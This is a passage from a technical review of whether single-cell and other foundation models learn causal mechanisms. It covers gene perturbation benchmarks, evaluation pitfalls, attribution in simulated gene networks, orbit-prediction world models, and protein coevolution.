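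Adding the separate effects of two changes can't predict interactions, where the combined effect differs from that sum. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 possible ones. No model identified them better than a baseline that always predicts no change from the control cells.

For most genes, the predictions of scGPT, UCE and scBERT did not vary from one perturbation to another. This is more informative than the error scores. Whatever the models contained about how genes affect each other, they used almost none of it to predict the effects of a perturbation.

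The other test is closer to a screen of new genes. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues withheld single knockdowns from the Replogle screens in K562 and RPE1 and from the Adamson screen. The baselines were the average over the training knockdowns and a linear model,

$$Y \approx G\,W P^{\top} + b,$$

where $Y$ holds the measured expression, each row of $G$ describes a measured gene with ten numbers, each row of $P$ describes a knocked-down gene with ten, $b$ is the average, and the fit determines $W$. None of the deep-learning models consistently beat either baseline.

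They then replaced parts of the linear model with what the larger models had learned. With gene descriptions from scGPT or scFoundation as $G$, the linear model did better than the average but not consistently better than with descriptions computed from the training data. It beat everything else when $P$ came from knockdowns in a different cell line, using RPE1 to predict K562 and the reverse. Measured responses to interventions therefore helped predict responses in another cell line, while pretraining on atlases gave only a small benefit over random descriptions.

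The comparison has limits. Geneformer doesn't predict expression after a knockdown, so Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had to attach a linear decoder to it. They left scFoundation out of the single-gene test because most of the genes it requires were missing. They used only four datasets, all from the kind of cell line that Geneformer's developers excluded from training. However, they asked the models' developers to review the code, and they gave UCE and scBERT the measured test values of the perturbed genes, which may have helped those models.

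In *A systematic comparison of computational methods for expression forecasting* (2023), Kernfeld and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on 11 datasets and reached a similar conclusion. The methods rarely beat simple baselines, especially on squared error, although performance depended strongly on the metric. According to ekernf01, published methods win more often on the dataset and metric used in their original paper, which suggests that their developers chose favourable tests, perhaps unknowingly.

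*Systema* (2025) found that, across ten datasets from five cell lines, predicting an average response worked about as well as using CPA, GEARS or scGPT. Its framework therefore scores models on how well they predict the effects specific to each perturbation. By that measure, the effects of unseen perturbations are much harder to predict than the usual metrics suggest.

### A better result, without a graph

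Cole, Huizing and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable large comparison of 2026 in *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction*. They tested more than 600 models, mostly on a collection with about 2,000 knockdowns in each of four cell lines. On the smaller Norman data, they too found little advantage over simple baselines. On the larger collection, the models differed clearly and reproducibly in performance. In K562, the best model closed 77 per cent of the gap between predicting the average response and the estimated limit set by experimental error.

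That figure comes from *nearest-neighbour regression*. Each gene has an embedding, a list of numbers from a model or database. To predict the effect of an unseen knockdown, the method finds the genes with the closest embeddings among those already knocked down and averages their measured responses. Losing one ribosomal gene, for example, probably has a similar effect to losing another.

The ten best embeddings all came from prior knowledge, meaning networks of protein associations such as STRING, annotations of gene function, or written descriptions of genes. Among the models trained on expression, scGPT and AIDO.Cell were clearly better than a simple statistical summary of the control cells, while Geneformer ranked below the average response. Cole and colleagues work for GenBio AI, which develops AIDO.Cell, but they ranked the prior-knowledge embeddings above the company's own model.

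STRING's links have no direction, and nearest-neighbour regression doesn't follow chains of effects from gene to gene. The regression gets all its causal information from knockdowns already measured. A forecast can therefore get most of the way to the experimental limit with a symmetric measure of gene similarity, and a foundation model that did equally well might work the same way.

Other 2026 comparisons are less encouraging. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* compared 13 methods across 25 datasets. It found that the predictions of fine-tuned foundation models vary too little between perturbations and underestimate synergy, and that no method consistently generalised to new cell types. *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* found that no design performed best throughout, and that the models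 that best organise unperturbed cells were not necessarily the best at predicting responses to perturbation.

### How a metric can manufacture significance

Many methods predict one expression profile per knockdown, but the scoring software requires many cells, so it copies the profile. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) shows how this copying affects the Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two groups of cells to decide whether a gene's expression has changed.

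Suppose that a predicted value is higher than in 65 of 100 control cells. Chance would give 50, so the excess is 15. With $n$ identical copies, $m$ distinct control values and $N = n + m$, the variance of this count is

$$\frac{nm}{12}\left[(N+1) - \frac{n^3-n}{N(N-1)}\right].$$

For a single copy, the standard deviation is 29.2 and the excess is an unremarkable 0.51 standard deviations. For 100 copies, the excess grows to 1,500 but the standard deviation grows only to 383, so the same prediction is 3.9 standard deviations from chance, with a p-value of about 0.0001. The copies add no information, but they inflate the number of standard deviations from chance by a factor of 7.62, as Panagopoulos and colleagues derive.

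In their benchmark of eight methods on six datasets, 67.1 per cent of all predicted effects passed the significance threshold, including some minuscule ones. This matters most for precision, the share of predicted responders that really respond. When they lengthened the list of genes from 50 to as many as 4,000, the method ranked first on precision changed in 86.7 per cent of cases, compared with at most a third for the other three metrics.

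After allowing for this, they found that a random forest, an ordinary machine-learning method, did best overall when it used Gene Ontology annotations and second best when it used embeddings from scFoundation. Pretraining on atlases thus seems to produce useful descriptions of genes, though curated annotations are better, which agrees with Cole and colleagues' ranking. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* considers it still open whether foundation models beat simple baselines, because they do so on some metrics in more recent benchmarks.

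### Deleting a gene in Geneformer

Geneformer's developers proposed another way to forecast an intervention. They delete a gene from the ranked list that represents a cell, run the model again, and measure how far the vectors for the other genes or the whole cell move. This *in silico deletion* needs no knockdown data, but it gives only a distance or a direction, such as a shift from diseased towards healthy cells, rather than a direct prediction of expression.

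In the 2023 paper that introduced the model, Theodoris and colleagues tested a few of the simulated deletions in heart muscle cells grown from stem cells. Knocking out TEAD4, a transcription factor whose deletion had a large effect in the model, weakened the cells' contractions. Knocking out some genes identified with the model as possible treatment targets improved contraction in cells with a mutation that causes heart disease.

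Laboratory experiments confirmed these predictions, and did so in ordinary heart cells rather than a leukaemia line. But a few confirmed cases don't give a hit rate, and a hit rate means little without a comparison. Suppose 12 of 100 genes predicted by the model have the expected effect, compared with 4 of 100 genes chosen at random. The model has tripled the yield, which could save a laboratory a lot of work. But if 12 of 100 genes chosen by coexpression with known disease genes also have the effect, the model's internal graph has added nothing beyond correlation.

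The choice of experiments can also hide errors about the direction of causation. For example, a model might treat the association between a transcription factor and its target as causal in both directions. For 100 such pairs, it would make 200 predictions, and only the 100 from factor to target would be right. A laboratory that knocked out only the transcription factors would confirm every prediction it tested and find none of the errors. Knocking out the targets as well would reveal them.

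A weaker contraction is also a total effect on a tissue. Many different internal graphs could lead to the same prediction, so confirming it supports all of them equally.

Knockdown data can also improve a model of this kind. Cole and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest AIDO.Cell model on measured knockdown responses in K562, using a version of in silico knockout. It predicted withheld knockdowns better than either nearest neighbours or a small neural network using the model's original embeddings. They infer that the model captures relevant biology beyond the similarity of genes. However, fine-tuning the same model a second way made its predictions worse, and Cole and colleagues warn that current screens are small enough for large models to overfit. The gain also can't be credited to the atlas alone, because the model was fine-tuned on responses to real knockdowns.

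### STATE and training on interventions

Training on interventions removes the ambiguity between X and Y described earlier, but only for genes that the screen knocked down. For the rest, the model has to extrapolate from other genes or other cell lines.

STATE, released by the Arc Institute, is trained on such screens. An encoder converts each control cell into a vector. A decoder adds a vector for the perturbation to each cell's vector, passes the results through eight attention layers and predicts the cells' expression after the perturbation. The attention is between cells, not genes, so its weights can't be read as one gene regulating another, even in principle.

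Cole and colleagues compared how well STATE and a plain neural network predict the effects of known perturbations in cell lines with little or no training data. The plain network did as well as STATE or better on three of six combinations of dataset and metric. Replacing the plain network's gene embeddings with arbitrary labels made little difference on most metrics. Arbitrary labels contain no information about how genes relate, so the network must have relied on each gene's measured effects in other cell lines.

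In *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the internals of STATE's decoder. They paired it with three encoders (STATE's own SE-600M, Tahoe-x1 and scGPT). For each of four cell lines, they trained the decoder on all the knockdowns in the other three lines and some of those in the target line, then tested it on the target line's remaining knockdowns. They measured accuracy as the correlation across genes between predicted and measured changes.

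They intervened on the output of the first attention layer. For one knockdown, this output is a table with a row for each control cell, and they found it to be nearly *rank one*,

$$X_p \approx \sigma\, u\, v^{\top},$$

which means that the layer adds the same vector $v$ to every cell, only scaled differently. Keeping this component and discarding the rest hardly changed the accuracy with the first two encoders. Replacing the output with a random direction reduced the accuracy to almost nothing for SE-600M and by more than half for Tahoe-x1. The same replacement in any later layer did little.

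The clearest result came from swapping directions between knockdowns. Zhang and colleagues took pairs of knockdowns with dissimilar responses, both of which the decoder predicts well, and replaced the direction $v$ of one knockdown with that of the other, the donor. The prediction then came closer to the donor's measured response in every pair for SE-600M and in 90 per cent of pairs for Tahoe-x1. Because the swap changed the prediction in the expected way, it provides the kind of positive control that the attention ablations in the previous section lacked.

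The directions for different knockdowns lie in the same small subspace. Projecting the layer's 328-dimensional output onto between 4 and 32 fixed directions, estimated from the training knockdowns, preserved the accuracy, while projecting it onto random directions did not.

| Predictor | All withheld knockdowns | Knockdowns far from training |
|---|---|---|
| Average training response | 0.257 | 0.073 |
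| CPA | 0.384 | 0.117 |
| STATE decoder with SE-600M | 0.374 | 0.093 |
| Same, first layer reduced to rank one | 0.372 | 0.092 |
| Linear regression on the same inputs | 0.377 | 0.148 |
| STATE decoder with Tahoe-x1 | 0.438 | 0.140 |
| Same, first layer reduced to rank one | 0.435 | 0.142 |
| Linear regression on the same inputs | 0.398 | 0.159 |
| STATE decoder with scGPT | 0.337 | 0.071 |
| Same, first layer reduced to rank one | 0.265 | 0.039 |
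| Linear regression on the same inputs | 0.367 | 0.140 |

"Far" means that the measured response is more than 0.5 in cosine distance from every response in the training data. In HepG2 liver cells, the decoder accurately predicts the response to losing the ribosomal gene RPL6, because knockdowns of other ribosomal genes have similar effects. It predicts the response to losing SNAPC5 badly, because no knockdown in the training data has a similar effect.

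Zhang and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck limits the decoder's reliability. The interventions show that a few directions are enough for the decoder's current accuracy, but not that a wider layer would do better on unfamiliar knockdowns. Linear regression, which has no attention layer, and CPA both lose more than half their accuracy far from the training data, so the loss may come mostly from what the screens contain. Measurement noise probably adds to it, because a knockdown with a weak effect has a noisy measured response, which will be far from every training response and hard for any method to predict.

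The decoder also doesn't use everything in the screens. Averaging the five training responses closest to the *measured* response gave a mean score 0.137 higher than the decoder's. Nobody could make this prediction before the experiment, but its higher score shows that the training data contained better matches than the decoder found.

A biologist choosing experiments can use the distance from a *predicted* response to its nearest training response as a warning, without new data, that the prediction may be inaccurate. This distance has an average rank correlation with accuracy of 0.81 in magnitude, nearly as strong as the 0.88 when the distance is calculated from the measured response instead. The warning is less reliable when a whole gene family is missing from training.

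These results suggest that the decoder assigns each knockdown a position among known responses. This is a causal mechanism inside the model, which Zhang and colleagues tested by intervention. But it links a perturbation to an overall response, with no evidence of steps from one gene to another. They also haven't established what the directions represent biologically. They checked STATE's predictions and part of its internal graph, but not whether that graph matches gene regulation.

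### Models with an explicit graph

A developer can instead build a graph into the model, which lets people check the graph itself. But a graph doesn't guarantee good forecasts. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* reports that GEARS outperformed a baseline that inferred a regulatory network and passed the effect of each knockdown along its edges. GEARS also uses a graph, but its edges come from shared Gene Ontology annotations rather than regulation.

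In *PerturbPFN*, Gao, Hernández-Lobato and Guo (2026) describe a model whose predictions have to pass through a directed graph. They trained it entirely on simulated systems of 40 to 60 genes, where they knew every edge. Given examples of perturbations and responses, the model estimates a graph without loops, as well as which genes a new drug acts on and how strongly. It then calculates the drug's effects gene by gene along the edges.

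On 1,024 new simulated systems, the model's ranking of possible edges had an AUROC of 0.813. When it chose as many edges as the true graph had, its F1 was 0.326, so only about a third of its edges were right. Yet its predicted responses pointed in roughly the right direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.744 to the true ones. A model can therefore predict fairly well with a graph that is mostly wrong, even when it must use that graph to make predictions.

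Gao and colleagues tested seven methods on real cells, using 12 combinations of cell line and drug and withholding the highest dose. PerturbPFN came second overall, behind a method based on random forests. It had data on lower doses of the same drug, so this was easier than predicting the effects of a new drug.

They checked its graph separately with GeneRNIB, a benchmark that scores networks inferred from the blood cells of 38 donors.

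| What the benchmark measures (higher is better) | Correlation | GRNBoost2 | PerturbPFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with active pathways | 0.469 | 0.557 | 0.641 |
| Agreement with transcription-factor binding | 0.110 | 0.113 | 0.115 |
| Chosen regulators predict their targets' expression | 0.615 | 0.608 | 0.225 |
| Network helps predict perturbed expression | 0.188 | 0.158 | 0.073 |

PerturbPFN scored highest on pathways, which are weak evidence of direction, and barely differed from correlation on binding. It did much worse than correlation on the two measures of prediction. The test may be unfair to PerturbPFN, because the model was designed to infer edges from responses to interventions and the donors' cells provide only baseline expression. Gao and colleagues also point out that a graph for propagating effects need not match a curated list of regulatory relationships.

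*Towards Universal Gene Regulatory Network Inference*, the ICML paper, takes the opposite approach, trying to extract a graph from existing single-cell models. It uses two techniques, Virtual Value Perturbation and Gradient Trajectory, which are meant to reveal regulatory information that ordinary use of the model leaves hidden. Virtual Value Perturbation changes a gene's activity in the model's input and tracks the internal response. The paper reports that features built with these techniques predict regulation for unseen genes significantly better than existing methods do.

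If that holds up, the models contain more than their poor forecasts show. But the perturbations are virtual, and the benchmark scores the inferred links, not forecasts of a laboratory screen. Predicting the effects of withheld knockdowns from the same links, and comparing the results with predictions from coexpression links, would test whether the extracted graph helps predict interventions.

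## Simulated systems whose true mechanism is known

In a simulation, researchers write down the domain graph before they generate any data, so gaps in a reference list such as TRRUST can't explain a mismatch with a model's internal graph. Researchers can also intervene on every variable, not just a tenth of the genes. But an invented system may be easier or harder to learn than a cell.

### A network of 128 genes

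Rezaei Jafari and colleagues simulated cells with 128 genes for *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*. Each gene has ten direct regulators, chosen at random, and each edge has a random sign and a strength between 1 and 3. The activities $x$ of the genes change over time according to

$$dx = (Ax + b + \gamma)\,dt + \sigma\,dw,$$

where $A$ contains the edges, $b$ sets the baseline, $\gamma$ is the push from a perturbation, and the last term is random noise. The simulator then draws noisy RNA counts from these activities. A second version of the network, or *context*, replaces half of each gene's regulators.

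A perturbation shifts the average steady state by $-A^{-1}\gamma$. This is the total effect from the linear sketch at the start of the report, with $A$ in place of $B - I$. The direct effect on other genes is $A\gamma$. The researchers can calculate both exactly for every gene, which is impossible in a laboratory.

They trained scGPT from scratch on 8 million unperturbed cells, with the usual task of filling in hidden expression values. They then joined it to the decoder of STATE, the perturbation model from the previous section, and trained the combination on 5 million control cells and 1 million perturbed ones, which together cover perturbations of all 128 genes.

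The test cells were new, but all 128 perturbations also occur in the training data. The model receives the perturbed gene as a code that contains no information about how genes relate, so it could learn each of the 128 responses separately, without any graph. Good predictions here would therefore be weaker evidence of a graph than good predictions for perturbations withheld from training.

In 96.2 per cent of comparisons, the predicted profile was closer to the true average for its own perturbation than to the true average for another. But the model's error over all genes was 0.855, higher than the 0.606 from a baseline that always predicts the average perturbed cell. On the 20 genes that changed most, the model had a lower error than the baseline, 1.123 against 1.256.

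A model can identify perturbations this well despite such large errors. If responses typically lie 0.606 from their average, two unrelated responses are about $\sqrt{2} \times 0.606 = 0.857$ apart. A prediction that is off by 0.855 in an unrelated direction is then $\sqrt{0.855^2 + 0.857^2} = 1.21$ from a wrong profile, so the right profile is still clearly the nearest.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

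To find out what the predictions depended on, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used *layer-wise relevance propagation*, an attribution method. It starts from one output, such as the predicted expression of gene $j$, and divides that number among the inputs by working backwards through the network. In a simple layer with inputs $a_i$ and weights $w_{ij}$, input $i$ receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\,R_j,$$

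where $R_j$ is the relevance of output $j$. Suppose a unit has inputs 2 and 1 with weights 3 and −1, so that its output is 6 − 1 = 5. The first input receives a relevance of 6 and the second −1, which still add up to 5. Attention and normalisation layers need their own rules, but these also aim to preserve the total.

For a perturbation of gene $i$, the researchers trace relevance back from the predicted expression of each gene $j$ in turn and record how much reaches the perturbation input. Repeating this for all 128 perturbations fills a 128-by-128 matrix, in which each entry scores a candidate edge from $i$ to $j$. These entries are the *perturbation relevance* scores. The researchers make a second matrix, of *gene relevance* scores, by following the relevance back through scGPT to the expression of gene $i$ in the control cell.

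Both scores describe how the model calculates its prediction, which may differ from how the system works. In the earlier example of genes X and Y, a Y value of 2 has a relevance of 1.6 for the predicted X, even in the systems where Y has no effect on X.

The scores seem to describe the model's arithmetic fairly well. When the researchers removed the perturbation input, the correlation between predicted and true responses fell from 0.506 to 0.035. The resulting changes in the output had a rank correlation of 0.814 in magnitude with perturbation relevance. On classifiers of real cells, the method also identified influential genes better than gradients or attention did.

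### Recovery of direct and indirect edges

The researchers checked whether each score ranked a gene's direct targets near the top, matched the direct effects in sign, and correlated with the total effects. A typical gene directly targets only about 10 of the 127 other genes. They developed the analysis on one context and looked at the other only after finalizing the procedure. The results were similar in both.

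Measured responses in the simulated cells matched the true graph much better than anything derived from the model did. The training data include a perturbation of every gene, which should in principle be enough to identify the whole graph. The ambiguity between X and Y therefore can't explain the gap, and the model failed to capture information that its training data contained.

Perturbation relevance did about as well as the model's predicted responses, and slightly better on total effects. Attribution therefore added little to what could be learned about the graph from the model's predictions alone.

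Gene relevance is closer to the question about Geneformer and scGPT because it passes through the part of the model that was first trained on unperturbed cells. It ranked direct targets modestly but significantly better than chance (p = 0.001, the lowest value possible with the test's 999 random networks). It did not recover the signs of the direct effects or the total effects.

The failure on signs may come from how the scores were compared with the true effects. The true effects change sign with the direction of the push, which was random, whereas gene relevance depends mostly on the gene's level in an unperturbed cell. A score that perfectly matched the signs in $A$ would then be right for upward pushes and wrong for downward ones, so its sign accuracy would be about 50 per cent. The same problem affects the correlation with total effects. Multiplying each score by the direction of the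 push would fix both.

Masking the perturbed gene in the control cell tests more directly whether the prediction depends on that gene. The effects of masking recovered direct edges only weakly, and they matched the true network little better than they matched the random networks.

### How the choice of control changes the result

The random networks in these tests preserve each gene's number of regulators and targets, as do the shuffled lists in Kendiukhov's attention study. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also tested what an analyst would conclude knowing less of the true graph. For each perturbation, they took the six genes with the largest measured responses and revealed only which of these were direct targets. They counted how many of the revealed targets were among a score's 20 highest-ranked genes.

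Every score clearly beat two common controls, which replaced the targets with random genes or swapped perturbations, so under those controls the scores look like evidence of regulation. But no score matched the true targets significantly better than it matched the degree-preserving random networks.

For example, suppose a score ranks all six strong responders in its top 20, and two of them are direct targets. The score looks impressive because it finds both targets, when each would have only a 16 per cent chance of being in the top 20 if genes were ranked at random. But if the network were rewired so that a different two of the six were direct targets, the score would find both of those as well. It identifies genes that respond strongly but doesn't distinguish direct from indirect effects.

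Tests against TRRUST may have the same weakness, because biologists are more likely to discover and publish targets that respond strongly. A short list with a weak control can make a model appear to have learned regulation when it has learned only which genes respond.

The researchers also used ten baseline models, five with random weights throughout and five that combined the trained scGPT with a random decoder. After five rounds of training on the perturbation data, the relevance scores recovered more of the revealed targets than these baselines did, but the predicted responses did not. Recovery improved with further training. The architecture alone therefore can't explain the scores, although the gain from training on this test may again come from information about strong responders.

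Attribution was more clearly useful for flagging bad predictions. Across perturbations, the share of relevance that reached the perturbation input had a rank correlation of 0.897 with accuracy, and 0.666 after adjusting for properties of the predicted response. Calculating this share doesn't require knowing the true graph.

The study covers one trained model and one kind of simulation. The simulated gene network is random, every gene has the same number of regulators, and all effects between genes are linear. Real gene networks are far less uniform, and a model might recover their structure better or worse.

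### Orbits predicted without Newton's law

Kepler found that planets move in ellipses. Newton later explained these orbits by the force of gravity, which also applies to falling objects and tides. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits also learns this force.

The training data came from 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one to ten planets subject only to their star's gravity. Each coordinate was divided into 7,000 bins, and a model with 109 million parameters was trained to predict the next position from the earlier ones. On new systems, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position for predictions one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller for predictions 100 steps ahead.

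Newton's law gives the strength of the force between a planet and its star as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses and $r$ is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues argue that a model organised around this law should learn to predict forces from a few examples. They call this tendency to favour some answers over others, when the data allow several, an *inductive bias*. They trained the model further on 1 per cent of the force vectors in our own solar system, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor. A simple method that averaged the forces in the two most similar known states did well, but it had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

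They then trained the model to predict the strength of the force in thousands of systems. They applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to five samples of its predictions.

| Sample | Formula for the predicted force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\left(\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)+1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
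| 3 | $\cos\left(\sin\left(0.48/m_1\right)\right)$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

The same search recovered Newton's law in all five samples when the predictions came from the method with access to the true state. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same trained model, and three of the formulas don't include distance. A simpler explanation is that the predictions follow no short formula, so the search fits noise and returns a different formula each time.

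The orbits also don't contain all the information that the force test requires. If only its star pulls on a planet, the planet's mass doesn't affect its path, so a light planet and a heavy one can follow the same orbit even though the force on the heavy one is greater. To compensate, the researchers gave the model two force values from each test system. Missing masses can't explain the poor force vectors in our solar system, because the researchers scaled each planet's largest force to 1, which removes the effect of its mass. Missing masses also can't explain another wrong formula, $m_1/e^{r}$, from an experiment with two bodies of similar mass, because the bodies' motion around each other reveals both masses.

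A more basic difficulty is that Newton's law is only one correct description of the training data. Vafa and colleagues calculated the trajectories by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at any time. For a planet attracted only by its star, this gives the same orbit as Newton's law, so a model can predict every position without calculating a force. If the planets also attracted one another, fixed ellipses would not predict their paths exactly, and calculating forces would be more useful.

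Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and its preferred next move was legal 99.9 per cent of the time. When they trained it further on small artificial tasks, it tended to give the same answer for different boards that allowed the same next moves. Predicting legal next moves doesn't require distinguishing such boards.

However, the model had learned more about the board than this result suggests. After further training, it was 95.6 per cent accurate at predicting which colour had more tiles, compared with 75.4 per cent for a transformer trained from random weights. Yet that transformer did as well or better on the two measures of inductive bias. A model can therefore score low on those measures and still have usable information about the state of the system.

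### Fine-tuning, bins and context length

*The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) attributes the poor force predictions to the test, concluding that the model contained the correct physics until further training destroyed it. When the researchers repeated the solar-system experiment, further training gave Jupiter's predicted forces a correlation of about −0.9 with the true ones, as if the sun repelled the planet. A probe that read the model's activity without changing its weights reached a correlation above 0.85, although it worked less well for Venus and Uranus.

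A good probe result doesn't show that the model calculates a force. With the sun at the origin and the planet at position $\mathbf{r}$, the force on a circular orbit of radius $R$ is

$$\mathbf{F} = -\frac{G m_1 m_2}{R^3}\,\mathbf{r},$$

which is just the position multiplied by a negative constant. Jupiter's orbit is nearly circular, so a probe that could read only its position would predict its force almost perfectly.

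Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, look for the cause in the original training. In the model released by Vafa and colleagues, each of the 7,000 bins starts with a random vector, so neighbouring positions are unrelated until training relates them. Liu and colleagues tried to read the coordinates from the trained vectors with a linear probe and reached an $R^2$ of only 0.86. In small experiments with sine waves, they found that

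$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33},$$

where $D$ is the amount of training data and $V$ the number of bins. By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map of positions.

They then trained small transformers on continuous coordinates instead of bins. Small errors accumulated, and the predicted planets often fell into the sun or flew away. Adding noise to the training inputs largely prevented this, and these models predicted orbits better than the best models with bins. But even they did not represent the force precisely unless their input was limited to the last two positions.

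| Positions available to the model | $R^2$ for reading the force | $R^2$ for reading the shape of the ellipse | Long forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | less accurate |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | more accurate |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a short context produces a Newtonian model and a long one a Keplerian model. The evidence comes from probes, however, and the force may be readable for a trivial reason. For a short time step $\Delta t$, the force per unit of mass is roughly

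$$\frac{\mathbf{r}_{t+1} - 2\mathbf{r}_t + \mathbf{r}_{t-1}}{\Delta t^2}.$$

If a layer contains the last two positions and an accurate prediction of the next, a linear probe can compute the horizontal and vertical components of the force from them, whether or not the model used the force to make its prediction. This calculation doesn't explain why a linear probe can also recover the strength of the force, because strength is not a linear function of the components. Ablating the direction the probe found would test whether the predictions depend on it.

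The success with two positions also depends on every star in this dataset having the same mass, whereas Vafa and colleagues varied the mass. Two positions aren't enough to determine how strongly an unfamiliar star pulls, so a model would need at least three to predict orbits around stars of different masses.

Changing the system would distinguish the two mechanisms better than a probe can. If a star suddenly lost half its mass, Newton's law with the new mass would give the right path, but a model that continued the old ellipse would not. Liu and colleagues expect Newtonian models to predict better under unfamiliar conditions, but they didn't test this. Their two-position model would probably fail in this case, because the new mass can't be inferred from its inputs. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) uses a related design, with pairs of test systems that differ in one parameter.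 Unlike the original force test, it also gives comparison methods the same information about masses and velocities.

### Transformers that learn a causal graph

A transformer trained only to predict can learn the correct causal graph if the data are suitable. In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024), Nichani, Damian and Lee studied sequences in which each position has at most one parent, an earlier position that influences it. The graph is the same for every sequence, but the probabilities linking parent to child differ between sequences. To predict well, a model has to estimate these probabilities from parent–child pairs earlier in the same sequence. Nichani and colleagues prove that, in a simplified two-layer transformer, training makes the first layer's attention concentrate on each position's parent.

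The proof relies on mutual information, which measures how much one position's value helps predict another's. During training, the attention weight between two positions grows faster when their mutual information is higher. A parent has the highest mutual information with its child, because any influence from further back passes through the parent and weakens on the way. For example, if neighbouring positions in a chain have a correlation of 0.8, a position's correlation with its grandparent is 0.64.

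The model thus finds causes by finding the strongest association, which works only because the order of the sequence is assumed to determine the direction of every arrow, each position to have at most one parent, and no causes to be hidden. The proof also assumes that the two layers are trained in separate stages, and it restricts how the probabilities vary between sequences.

Genes meet none of the first three conditions. Suppose two positions share a parent and each has a correlation of 0.8 with it. Their correlation with each other is only 0.64, so the later position correctly attends to the parent. If the parent is hidden, the strongest remaining association is between the two children, and attention will link them although neither affects the other. In a single-cell model, the same process would turn coexpression into false edges.

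Later work allows a token to have more than one parent. *Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen, Wang and Yang, 2024) analyses a more realistic transformer on sequences in which a token depends on several earlier ones. *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information* (2025) proves that attention can recover more general acyclic graphs, but it replaces the usual prediction objective with one that makes different attention heads learn different parents.

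### Whether training must encourage mechanisms

Posner and colleagues cite the orbit experiment as the starkest example of the gap between prediction and explanation. They illustrate this gap with a flagpole and its shadow. If we know the sun's angle, we can calculate the shadow's length from the pole's height, or the height from the length. Both calculations predict equally well, as with genes X and Y, but only the height explains the length. They therefore argue that mechanisms can't simply be extracted after training.

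Their proposed alternative, a *Mechanistic World Model*, would learn a library of simple mechanisms and combine them in different ways to describe different systems. Its training would minimise

$$\Omega_p + \Omega_c + \sum_e L_e,$$

where $L_e$ is the prediction error in environment $e$, $\Omega_p$ penalises complicated variables and mechanisms, and $\Omega_c$ encourages their reuse across environments. Posner and colleagues acknowledge that no existing system does all of this, and that scale alone might eventually produce some of the same properties.

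The orbit experiment supports the claim that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a particular mechanism. The simulated gene network provides less support because that model predicted poorly, though it does show that a model trained on interventions can still miss much of the causal graph.

Nichani and colleagues' result counts against the stronger claim that explanatory structure cannot simply be extracted after training. They trained a transformer only to predict, and the causal graph could then be read from its attention. The transformer learned the graph because good prediction requires it and because the order of the sequence determines which way the arrows point. Designers may therefore be able to encourage models to learn mechanisms through the choice of data and task, without adding penalties to the objective.

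The experiments by Liu and colleagues partly support Posner and colleagues, since a simple restriction on the model made the force easier to read. But the restriction also made long forecasts worse, at least on familiar orbits, whereas Posner and colleagues expect the abstractions that explain a system well to improve prediction too.

A mechanism built into a model can still be wrong, as most of PerturbPFN's graphs were, and penalizing complexity wouldn't necessarily help. For planets pulled only by their star's gravity, an ellipse is already a simple description that fits every system. For genes X and Y, the two possible arrows are equally simple, so only the sum over environments could distinguish them, and only if the environments differ in a way that affects the two arrows differently.

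## Models of protein and DNA sequence

Models of protein sequence are the usual example of networks that learned something physical from correlations alone. Developers train them only to fill in missing parts of sequences, yet researchers can use them to recover which parts of a folded protein touch. Posner and colleagues contrast this success with the results for Geneformer and scGPT. Part of the contrast is real, but part of it arises because researchers tested the protein models on an easier question.

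### Coevolution and indirect correlation

A protein is a chain built from 20 kinds of amino acid that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Each position in the chain is a *residue*. Two residues are in *contact* if they are close together in the folded protein, even if they are far apart along the chain. The cutoff is usually 8 or 10 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre).

When two amino acids touch in a folded protein, their positions tend to change together across related proteins, which biologists call *coevolution*. For example, suppose a positively charged lysine touches a negatively charged glutamate, and a mutation replaces the lysine with a second glutamate. The two negative charges repel each other, so the protein may fold badly unless another mutation replaces the original glutamate with a positively charged amino acid. Biologists look for coevolution in a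 multiple sequence alignment, a table with a row for each related protein and a column for each position.

The difficulty is that positions can also change together without touching. Suppose residue A touches B and B touches C, but A doesn't touch C. If neighbours have a correlation of 0.8 and A and C are linked only through B, then A and C have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A ranking by correlation would place this false contact above a real one with a correlation of 0.5. The partial correlation, which holds B fixed, removes it:

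$$r_{AC\cdot B} = \frac{r_{AC} - r_{AB}\,r_{BC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AB}^2)(1-r_{BC}^2)}} = \frac{0.64 - 0.64}{0.36} = 0.$$

Inverting the covariance matrix does this for every pair at once. For the chain,

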